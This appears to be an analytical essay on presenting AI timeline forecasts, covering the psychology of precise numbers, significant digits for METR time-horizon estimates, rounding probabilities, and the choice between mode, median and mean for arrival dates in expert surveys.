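Zhang and Schwarz explain these results with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much detail as is useful and no more than she can support, so they treat "52 weeks" as a claim to know the date fairly well. If so, the effect should disappear when the speaker couldn't know the date or can't be trusted.

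To test this, they told 128 people that a new type of car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and asked how long any delay would be. When the news came from the manufacturer's chief research officer, people expected an average delay of 17.6 months after "2 years" but only 9.6 months after "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the averages were 17.4 and 13.8 months, which was not a statistically significant difference. The evidence that the source mattered was weak on this measure (p = 0.08), but stronger when people rated the chance of an on-time launch. In a further test, they told 65 people that a power company had promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours". The wording changed expectations when the company had a reputation for honesty, but not when it had a history of falsifying its financial reports.

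### Precise anchors

People who start from a given number, called an anchor, and adjust it to reach their own estimate usually stay too close to it. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted even less when the anchor was precise. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. A buyer who sees a car priced at $28,000 might move down in steps of $500 or $1,000, but from $27,750 she might move in steps of $50 or $250 and stop closer to the asking price.

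The basic result seems sound. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repeat of one of the five studies. The repeat supported the main claim but didn't find an interaction reported in the original.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, also reproduced the effect, but found it was negligible when the price seemed to come from a computer program. They asked 112 people what a shop had paid for a DVD drive that it was selling for $30 or $29.75. People guessed $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Other participants saw a computer program that appeared to calculate the same price as an average over several shops. They guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one. Zhang and Schwarz think people expect a human speaker to have chosen the digits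 for a reason, but don't expect this of a program.

This could matter for AI forecasts that come from simulations. A reader who sees "2031.4" on a chart of model output may ignore the decimal because a computer printed it. If a newspaper then reports that an expert expects the milestone in May 2031, the same precision seems to be the expert's choice. Nobody has tested this with AI forecasts, but the DVD study suggests that the newspaper's version would have more influence.

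### When extra digits backfire

As of March 2016, all 49 published studies had found that more precise anchors have a stronger effect. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, suspected that this was because nearly all the participants had been amateurs. They gave a house listing to 230 people without professional negotiating experience and 223 German estate agents with an average of 17 years' experience. The asking price varied in precision, from €980,000 to figures as precise as €978,781.63. Everyone made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay.

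Amateurs were willing to pay more with each extra digit. Estate agents were too, but only up to a point, after which they offered less. The curve fitted to their answers peaks at about five digits, as in €978,790. The agents thought that sellers who asked for very exact prices were less competent. The turning point is uncertain, because the difference in curvature between the agents and the amateurs narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). But Loschelder and colleagues found the same overall pattern across five experiments with 1,320 people, including negotiations over jewellery, cars and jobs. Experts stopped penalizing a precise price when it came with a reason that made the seller look competent.

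Precision can also fail with the general public. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011), Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues had 3,422 American adults fill in a mock calculator for their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site then showed each person a randomly chosen result, which was 2%, 2.1%, 2.13%, 2.133%, or a figure just below 2% with one to three decimal places.

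Whole numbers did best. Between 7% and 10% more participants rated them highly believable than decimals, but the differences in average ratings were tiny, and most people who compared two of the figures considered them equally believable. The effect on memory was larger. People who had seen decimals had roughly 30–40% lower odds of remembering the risk to within 50% of its value, and the risk felt slightly larger to them. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) treats this advantage of less precise numbers as a finding from memory research and applies it to the design of algorithms that predict reoffending.

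The difference may be too small to notice in everyday behaviour. In *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, Krull, Boecker and Loschelder (2021) put up posters by the lifts in a German university saying that seven minutes of climbing stairs helps cut the risk of a heart attack by "60%" or "61.87%". Neither version changed how many people took the stairs. This is weak evidence about the effect of extra digits, though, because in the experiment that counted stair users, about 90% of people were already taking the stairs before the posters went up.

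The conflicting results mostly make sense if readers take extra digits as a claim to precise knowledge and then consider whether the speaker could have it. Amateurs don't know how exactly anyone can value a house, so they assume the seller has good reason for a precise price. Estate agents do know, and they think less of her for it. Most people can see that an online calculator is unlikely to estimate their lifetime cancer risk accurately to three decimal places from 11 questions. The calculator is also a computer program, and extra digits from a program had no effect in the DVD study either.

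Witteman and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and whole numbers may just be easier to take in. The experiments also measured different things, so a precise number could shift a reader's own estimate towards it even if she finds it slightly less believable and soon forgets it.

Most readers of AI forecasts are probably like the amateur house buyers, because they can't tell how precisely anyone can predict when an automated coder will arrive. Specialists are more likely to think less of a forecaster who says "March 2031". But the estate agents accepted precision when it came with a convincing reason, and a detailed simulation with pages of documentation may persuade specialists to accept a precise date, whether or not the simulation justifies it.

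### The digits a measurement supports

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the standard reference for metrologists, says it is usually enough to state an uncertainty to at most two significant digits and to round the estimate to match. If someone measures a table as 1,503.27 mm long with an uncertainty of 4.138 mm, she should write 1,503.3 mm with an uncertainty of 4.1 mm, or 1,503 mm with an uncertainty of 4 mm.

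The limit exists because nobody knows the uncertainty very precisely. If she estimated it from the spread of ten repeated measurements, her estimate would have an error of about 24% (1/√(2 × 9)). The true uncertainty could easily be 3 or 5 mm, so the last two digits of 4.138 mean nothing.

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a harder case. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is 18.6 hours wide, which for a bell-shaped distribution would be 3.92 standard uncertainties, so one standard uncertainty would be 4.7 hours. Under the rule, the estimate becomes 4.8 hours with an uncertainty of 4.7 hours, which has the permitted number of digits but implies a fair chance that the horizon is negative.

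The calculation fails because the uncertainty in a time horizon is multiplicative. The lower end of METR's interval is the estimate divided by 2.7, and the upper end is the estimate multiplied by 4.2. The rule makes more sense applied to the natural logarithm of the estimate in hours, which is 1.57 with a standard uncertainty of 0.62. That uncertainty corresponds to a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. A fair statement would be "about 5 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20 hours". Rounding 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours changes the estimate by 4%, which is trivial next to a factor of 1.9.

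METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method makes the same point more bluntly. Its author, who was also a main author on the original paper, has no idea whether the "true" horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is just below the previous best or 10% or 20% above it. The error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction. They became wider for Opus 4.5 because it could do most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to show where it fails.

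The error bars leave out timing conventions such as how METR averages several people's times for the same task. METR uses the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would have made those averages about 25% longer. The kind of task matters far more. METR found that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. By the note's estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. Anyone who quotes "4 hours 49 minutes" without adding "on software tasks" therefore leaves out the most important part of the figure while keeping the minutes, which matter least.

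Asking for a very high reliability can also require more precision than a benchmark has. A company may want to know the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete 99% of the time, which is its 99% horizon. METR thinks measuring this would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, whereas its original paper used about 170 tasks in total. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, even a perfect system would fail them, and METR would have to report its 99% horizon as zero.

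METR should publish the minutes in a data file, so that other researchers can rerun its code and check that they get 4 hours 49 minutes. The metrologists' guide also allows extra digits in figures that people will use in further calculations. But a sentence about what the system can do should give the figure as "about 5 hours".

### The start year behind a doubling time

METR's doubling times are more reliable than its figure for any one system, but their digits can mislead in another way. METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which therefore depends on which systems METR includes. In January 2026 it published results for three start years. The last two columns of the table below show what each would imply, counting a month's work as 167 hours, as METR does.

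| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 5 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 33 months |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 22 months |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 15 months |

Rounding 88.6 days to 89 moves the date of a one-month horizon by about two days. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes instead of 5 hours moves it by five to eleven days, depending on the row. Changing the start year from 2024 to 2019 moves it by a year and a half. The decimal place accurately describes the fitted line, but it doesn't help anyone choose the start year, which affects the date most.

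Neither start year is obviously right. If progress really sped up around 2024, including the older systems makes the forecast too slow. If the recent systems happened to do unusually well, a line fitted only to them will exaggerate the trend, with fewer points to correct it. According to METR's note, a consistent error in the estimated human times for the longer tasks could also distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

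The long-run slope is more robust. It changes little whether GPT-2, a system from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because later systems' horizons are thousands of times longer. The note gives the long-run doubling time as six to seven months, which is better than 196.5 days because it has fewer digits and a coarser unit. Zhang and Schwarz's students trusted a date more when it came in weeks than in months or years, and readers probably also trust a doubling time more when it is in days. A forecaster could drop the decimal and give the start year instead, saying that the horizon has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, or about every three months since 2024.

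### Digits from a simulation

A Monte Carlo model can produce any number of stable digits if it is run enough times. If 30% of 10,000 simulated futures contain an automated coder by the end of 2030, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. A million runs would cut it to about 0.05 points, and the forecaster could report 30.2% and expect a rerun to give nearly the same figure.

The digits look reliable because every run uses the same assumptions. METR pointed out that changing one of them, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the AI Futures Project's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

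An invented example shows how much one input can change a forecast. Suppose an AI system needs ten more doublings, and the next will take 120 days. If every doubling takes the same time, the total is 1,200 days, or 3.3 years. If each takes a fixed multiple r of the time of the one before, the total is 120 × (1 − r¹⁰)/(1 − r) days. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the total falls to 782 days, or 2.1 years. If r is 1.1, the total rises to 1,912 days, or 5.2 years. A small error in r compounds with each doubling, and nobody can measure r well from the few doublings so far.

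Drawing r at random from a range doesn't remove the problem, because the forecaster still has to choose the range. Suppose she considers only two values, one giving a 55% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other a 5% chance. Her answer is 30% if she weights them equally and 35% if she gives the faster value 60% of the weight. She could hardly defend one split over the other, so the difference between 30% and 35% is partly a matter of taste. That difference is about ten times the standard error from 10,000 runs.

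Forecasters can find out how many digits a model supports by changing the doubtful inputs and running it again. If a reasonable change moves the answer by five percentage points, the model doesn't support a figure of 30.2%, however many times it has been run. The same applies to medical calculators. Witteman and colleagues mention a 55-year-old woman who could get a ten-year breast cancer risk of 2.1% from one website and 5.05399% from another. Both figures follow exactly from the sites' formulas, but they differ even in the first digit.

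### The case against rounding

Rounding can also mislead readers. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* gives the example of someone who puts the chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%. She might say "10%" to avoid seeming to claim accuracy to the nearest percent, but that misstates her estimate. Readers also can't tell whether her 10% is rough or exact. The LessWrong page *confidence confusion* describes the same dilemma with 31.5%. Saying "31.5%" to a general audience misleads them about the speaker's confidence, while rounding to 30% misleads them about her best estimate.

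A number stated alone has to convey both the estimate and its reliability. A forecaster can separate the two by stating 12% and adding how firm the estimate is, for instance by describing its resilience, or how little she expects it to change when new evidence arrives.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, provides the best evidence that fine distinctions are worth keeping. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to coarser probabilities that matched common verbal categories, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, very short-range questions or one particular scoring rule. So the exact percentages contained useful information, even if the forecasters couldn't have justified each percentage point.

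The result is stronger evidence against verbal categories than against mild rounding. On the scale that US intelligence analysts use, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so replacing a number with a category removes much more than the last digit. The tournament's questions also had answers that its organizers could score. People who forecast the arrival of superintelligence haven't had hundreds of similar questions to test whether they can tell a 12% chance from a 15% chance.

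Mild rounding reduces accuracy more for good forecasters than for poor ones. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds an error of up to 2.5 points either way, with a standard deviation of 5/√12, or 1.4 points. If a forecaster's probabilities are typically off by 10 points, rounding raises her total error only to √(10² + 1.4²), or 10.1 points. If they are typically off by 2 points, it raises her total error to about 2.5 points, an increase of nearly a quarter. Rounding also hides small changes of mind. A forecaster who moves from 13% to 17% over a year would publish 15% both times.

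The effect of rounding also depends on how high the probability is. Rounding to the nearest 5% turns 3% into 5% and 63% into 65%. Both change by two points, but the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) change by a much larger factor in the first case.

| Rounding | Odds before | Odds after | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 5% | 1 to 32.3 | 1 to 19 | Up 70% |
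| 63% to 65% | 1.70 to 1 | 1.86 to 1 | Up 9% |

Odds show how much evidence a change in a forecast requires. To justify moving from 3% to 5%, a forecaster would need evidence that is 1.7 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The same evidence would move her from 63% to 74%. Rounding 3% to 5% is therefore as large a step as rounding 63% to 74%, which few people would do.

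Whether this rounding matters depends on how the forecast is used. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, rounding its probability from 3% to 5% raises the expected loss from $30 million to $50 million, and a government that sets its safety budget in proportion to expected loss would spend two-thirds more. Rounding from 63% to 65% also adds $20 million, but that raises the expected loss only from $630 million to $650 million.

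Rounding 3% to 5% worsens a well-calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score by the same amount as rounding 63% to 65%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first rounding worsens her expected score more than five times as much as the second. People who care about rare catastrophes should prefer the logarithmic rule, because the Brier score barely changes when a forecaster states a small risk instead of a very small one.

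Rounding to whole percentages causes the same problem for smaller probabilities. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would become 0%, turning a small risk into an impossibility. Rounding it to 0.4% changes the odds by only 5%.

### A rule for forecasters

To decide how many digits to state, a forecaster can change her most doubtful assumption to another value she has no good argument against and see how far the forecast moves. She should keep the digits that stay roughly the same and round off the rest. Simulation error also limits how many digits she can justify, but doubt about her assumptions usually limits them more.

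For probabilities below 10%, a forecaster should count significant digits instead of decimal places, and keep one digit, or two if the first is a 1. Rounding 1.4% to 1% would cut the odds by almost 30%, while rounding 8.4% to 8% hardly matters. Above 90%, the same rule applies to the chance that the event won't happen, so 99.6% stays as it is because the remaining 0.4% has one significant digit. Between 10% and 90%, a forecaster with a good record on similar questions can reasonably use whole percentages. Anyone else loses little by rounding to the nearest 5%.

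Applied to figures from AI forecasting, the rule gives results like these:

| Calculated figure | Figure to publish |
|---|---|
| 4 h 49 min, interval 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | About 5 hours on software tasks, interval about 2 to 20 hours |
| Doubling time of 88.6 days | About three months, based on systems since 2024 |
| 30.2% of simulation runs, moving by 5 points with one input | About 30% |
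| 0.38% chance of extinction | 0.4% |

The rule only detects excess digits. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999% chance of doom satisfies it, because the remaining chance of survival, one in 100 million, has a single significant digit. The problem with his number is overconfidence, and removing some of the nines would change the forecast. Rounding also can't fix a date that moves from 2028 to 2050 when one input changes. The forecaster then has to publish a range, because any single year will look more certain than it is.

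## Choosing between mode, median and mean for an arrival date

Even when a forecaster publishes a range, people will ask her for a single date. People also volunteer such dates, and someone may claim "a two-year AGI timeline" without explaining what the two years refer to. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people mean the median, after first assuming they meant the mean (the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability). A commenter on the note usually thinks of the mode, which tends to be earlier. The three can be years apart for the same forecast.

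### Why the three dates differ

If a forecast has a single peak and is symmetrical around it, the mode, median and mean are the same. Forecasts of arrival dates are rarely symmetrical, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but could arrive decades later than expected. These late dates form a long tail on the right of a chart, so statisticians call the distribution right-skewed. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder ranged from five years before its median to more than fifty years after it.

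Uncertainty about the pace of progress is enough to skew a forecast toward later arrival dates. Suppose 12 units of work remain, and the pace is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 units a year. The paces are evenly spaced, but the waits are 6, 4 and 3 years. Compared with the middle case, slow progress adds two years to the wait and fast progress removes only one.

Forecasters often model such waits with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The distribution is set by the median wait and a measure of spread called sigma. Suppose a forecaster counts from January 2027 and chooses a median of 5 years and a sigma of 1. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between 1.8 and 13.6 years.

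Her most likely year is 2028, but it has only about a 13% chance, and 2029 is almost as likely. There is an 82% chance that the milestone arrives after 2028. Her median is the start of 2032. The mean wait is 5 × e^(1/2), or 8.2 years, which puts the mean in early 2035. The small chance of a very long wait makes the mean so late that there is a 69% chance the milestone arrives before it. Her 80% credible interval runs from 2028 to 2045.

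If she becomes less certain but keeps the same median, her most likely year can move earlier. With a sigma of 1.5, the most likely year is 2027 and the mean is in 2042. Anyone who follows only her most likely year will think she has learned something that suggests AI will arrive sooner, when she has only become less certain.

An even simpler forecast gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The most likely year is the next one, because arriving in any later year requires at least one year without success first. The median is in the seventh year and the mean is ten years. A forecaster with this view could correctly name the next year as the most likely one every year until the milestone arrived, even if that took decades.

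The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. In the kitchen-robot forecast, 2028 was the most likely single year at 18%, but the period from 2031 to 2035 had a 22% probability because it covered five years.

### When the milestone may never arrive

A lasting ban or an unrelated catastrophe could mean AI never reaches the milestone. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 20% chance and keeps the same lognormal distribution for the other 80%.

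| | Arrival certain | 20% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 (13%) | 2028 (10%) |
| Median | Start of 2032 | Late 2033 |
| Mean | Early 2035 | None |
| 10% quantile | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% quantile | Start of 2045 | None |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 41% | 33% |

Her median is now late in 2033, the date by which the original distribution gave a 62.5% chance of arrival, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The mean no longer exists, because the average can't be a finite date when some of the waits never end. The 90% quantile no longer exists either, because the total probability of arrival never rises above 80%. "Never" is now more likely than any single year, so it is the mode if it counts as an outcome.

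A forecast that includes some chance of "never" can still have a median, but the median is sensitive to that chance, which is very hard to estimate. If the chance rises from 20% to 40%, the median moves from late 2033 to early 2040, and at 50% or more there is no median date.

She can keep a mean by averaging only the futures in which the milestone arrives. This conditional mean is still early 2035, and the conditional median is still the start of 2032. Both are legitimate if she labels them as conditional, but neither changes when she raises the chance of "never", so they are poor summaries for anyone who wants to know whether the milestone will arrive.

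Another way is to cap the wait. If she counts every wait of more than 30 years as 30, including "never", the mean is about 12 years. The capped mean is useful for budgets. A foundation that plans to pay $1 million a year until the milestone arrives, but for no more than 30 years, would spend about $12 million on average, while its median spending would be about $7 million.

### The AI Futures Project's three dates

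AI Futures Project reports a modal year, a median arrival date and an "arrival date with median parameters", which it calculates by setting every model input to its median. This last figure can be calculated only for model outputs, because an all-things-considered forecast includes judgments that aren't inputs to any formula.

When only one input is uncertain, the date calculated from median parameters usually matches the median date from the simulation runs. In the example with 12 units of work, the median pace gives the median wait. The two dates differ when several uncertain inputs are combined.

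Suppose a milestone needs five steps, one after another, starting in January 2027. Each step independently has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18 months. The median for each step is six months, and adding the five medians gives mid-2029. But the milestone arrives then only if all five steps go quickly, and the chance of that is 0.6⁵, or 8%. The most likely result is two slow steps, which puts the milestone in mid-2031, and that date is also the median and the mean for the whole project.

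Scenario writers can make the same mistake without a model. If they always choose what is most likely to happen next, they will pick six months every time and finish in mid-2029. Each choice is reasonable, but together they describe a future in which nothing is delayed.

The size of the error depends on how closely the steps are related. If a single cause, such as the supply of chips, made all five steps fast or all five slow, the chance of finishing by mid-2029 would be 60%, and the early date would be right. Real projects probably fall between these extremes.

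Median inputs can also give a date later than the median arrival date. Suppose either of two independent research approaches would be enough, and each has an even chance of working within four years. The chance that at least one works by then is 75%, so the median arrival date is less than four years away. The AI Futures Project's model has many interacting inputs, so unless the group publishes both dates, readers can't tell whether the date from median parameters is earlier or later than the median, or by how much.

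Means are easier to combine. Each step takes 0.9 years on average, so five take 4.5 years on average, whether or not the steps are related. Medians don't add up like this. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that point. Adding the medians gives 2044, but the median for the second event is probably later, because both waits have long tails.

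### What an expert median of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its April and May 2026 survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The institute set a demanding standard for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

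It then asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The 2050 and 2047 dates answer the second question, so they apply only if the panel recognizes AGI this century. The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without this condition.

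If one forecaster held the experts' median views, the overall chances would look like this:

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Her overall median would be in the late 2050s. This correction is rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Even so, "experts expect AGI by 2050" is an overstatement, since the overall chance of AGI by then is closer to 40%.

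The 2050 figure is also a median of medians. Each expert has a date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and the institute reports the middle date. Experts who were each sure of the date to within a year could produce the same figure as experts who each allowed for half a century.

The median of several experts' medians can differ from the median of their combined forecast. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 40%. Two of them have medians after 2040, so the median of the three medians is also after 2040. But their average probability is 60%, so a forecast that averages their probabilities has a median before 2040.

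The choice between these methods can move a published date by years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compared them on a large survey of AI researchers. Taking the median of the probabilities for each year always gave a more confident forecast than averaging them, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. On the question of when machines could do every job, the probabilities for both 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%, so any single summary describes a view that few researchers held. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

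### How the wording of a question moves the date

That survey came from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The project has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The survey asks about dates in two ways. Some respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others give the probability that it will be feasible within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey randomly assigns each person one version and uses it throughout.

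AI Impacts also asks about two versions of full automation. One is high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Adamczewski gives the median raw answers from 2023:

| Milestone | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
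|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For tasks, the forecasts put an even chance at 2043 when people gave a year and at 2063 when they gave a probability. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers, and a reader who sees only that date won't know that the form of the question alone could shift the forecast by 20 years.

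The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the published median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The questions weren't quite parallel. The occupation questions came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, so respondents may have thought harder about what each job involves. The task questions also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

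Headlines can also leave out that assumption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, states the assumption in its abstract, giving the 2047 date only for a world in which "science continues undisrupted". A researcher who expected a major war to halt AI research for decades could still have answered 2047.

The survey's definitions of both milestones included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the time companies take to adopt the machines shouldn't explain the gap. Some readers have still attributed the gap to adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as needing "economic deployment" as well as capability.

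Most works that report a date from the survey avoid the problem by giving only one. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported the date for tasks, the date for occupations, or both. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. AI Impacts had also left the answers about occupations out of its earlier headline date of 2059, and acknowledges in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that this biased the date.

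The latest edition of the survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median is now 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap between the two has shrunk from 69 years to 56, and Grace and her colleagues still can't fully explain it. The median for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

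AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress. About 10% of those invited responded, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from survey to survey, so the steady move towards earlier dates is more informative than 2042 itself.

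Adamczewski wants a single headline result that gives tasks and occupations equal weight. His combined forecast from the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single result stops people from picking the date they prefer, but it hides the survey's most interesting finding, that researchers give incompatible answers to nearly equivalent questions. Reporting two dates, labelled "tasks" and "occupations", takes little more space and shows readers how unsettled the opinions are.

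The same survey shows how easily extreme answers can distort a mean. Among respondents who gave years, the median time until a 50% chance of automating all tasks was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For automating all occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years. One answer of a million years barely affects the median, but adds hundreds of years to the mean of a few thousand answers.

The median is also less affected by how AI Impacts processed the answers. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, but this type of curve can match only two of them exactly. Where the fit was poor, the worst error was always at the highest or lowest probability, not at 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. These errors hardly changed the combined results, but they are a reason to check the raw answers before quoting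 any one person's tail estimates.

### Which figures to publish

The median is the best choice for a forecaster who can give only one date. It exists as long as she thinks the milestone will probably arrive, and a few very late possibilities don't move it. But it doesn't show how late those possibilities are. She could move her 90% quantile from 2045 to 2145 without changing her median.

The mode suits a scenario, because a story has to be set at a particular time and the most likely year is a natural choice. But it summarizes a forecast badly, and a forecaster should publish it only with its probability, as in "2028 is the most likely year, at 13%". The mean is suited to calculating costs that build up every year, usually with a cap. Outside such calculations, it mostly reflects the far tail, the part of the forecast the forecaster knows least about.

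The probability that the milestone will have arrived by each of a few fixed years is more useful than any of these dates. These probabilities are still defined when the milestone might never arrive. Multiplying them by the probability of the condition turns a conditional forecast into an overall one, as with the panel's 80%, provided the milestone can't arrive if the condition fails. A reader with a deadline can also use them directly. Someone deciding whether to start a six-year degree in 2027 needs to know the chance of arrival by 2033, which the median alone can't provide.

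Giving the probability of arrival by a fixed year also makes changes of mind easier to follow. Lifland plotted a 2070 median for Kokotajlo based on a 30% chance by 2040. When Kokotajlo raised that chance to 40% in early 2020, the plotted median moved to 2050. The increase of ten percentage points moved the median by 20 years, mostly because of Lifland's guesses about the part of the distribution Kokotajlo hadn't stated.

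Forecasts of what AI will do by a fixed date can also be checked sooner than a median arrival date of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within weeks, it was clear that the experts had probably underestimated the pace of progress.

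People asked for the probability of arrival by a given year tend to imply later dates than people asked for the year by which arrival reaches a given probability. A forecaster should therefore answer both questions. If she gives 2043 as her median but puts the chance of arrival by 2043 at 30%, she has to decide which she believes before publishing either.

At a minimum, an arrival forecast would define the milestone and give the chances of arrival by three or four fixed years, the median, the chance of "never", and any condition the forecast depends on, with that condition's probability. Astral Codex Ten nearly does this in two short sentences, which define AGI and give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It omits only the chance that AGI never arrives, which is part of the remaining 25%.

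For the lognormal example with a 20% chance of "never", the published forecast could have these figures, rounded to the nearest 5%:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Arrives by the end of 2028 | 15% |
| Arrives by the end of 2030 | 35% |
| Arrives by the end of 2035 | 60% |
| Arrives by the end of 2045 | 75% |
| Never arrives | 20% |

She can add below the table that her median is late 2033, allowing for the chance that the milestone never arrives. If a newspaper has room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of the median year. She could say that the milestone is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2028 (15%) but will probably arrive by the end of 2045 (75%).

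## Stating a range that readers understand

Readers need to know what a forecast's range represents. "Between 2028 and 2060" could describe sampling error, one person's beliefs, disagreement among experts or the effect of changing an assumption.

METR's confidence intervals cover sampling error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the program draws task families at random from the test set, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. Adding tasks narrows the interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the intervals for recent systems shrank after METR raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

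A credible interval shows where one forecaster believes the value probably lies, and new data narrow it only if they make the forecaster more certain. A range of expert opinion shows how much experts' estimates differ. Some ranges have no probability attached and simply run from the result under one assumption to the result under another, like METR's range of 2028 to 2050 for the automated coder.

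People most often confuse how much experts disagree with how unsure each expert is. Suppose five experts all give a milestone an 80% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2060, with a median of 2036 (taking each date as the start of the year). A survey that reports only the range of their medians would report "2036 to 2036", even though each expert is unsure by decades. If five other experts had medians of 2028, 2031, 2036, 2045 and 2060, and each was sure of their own date to within a year, the survey would report "2028 to 2060", a far wider range than any of them would give.

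Averaging the experts' probabilities for each year captures both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. The variance of the averaged forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. If each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 6 years, and the experts' mean dates have a standard deviation of 8 years, the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²), or 10 years.

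### What readers picture between the two ends

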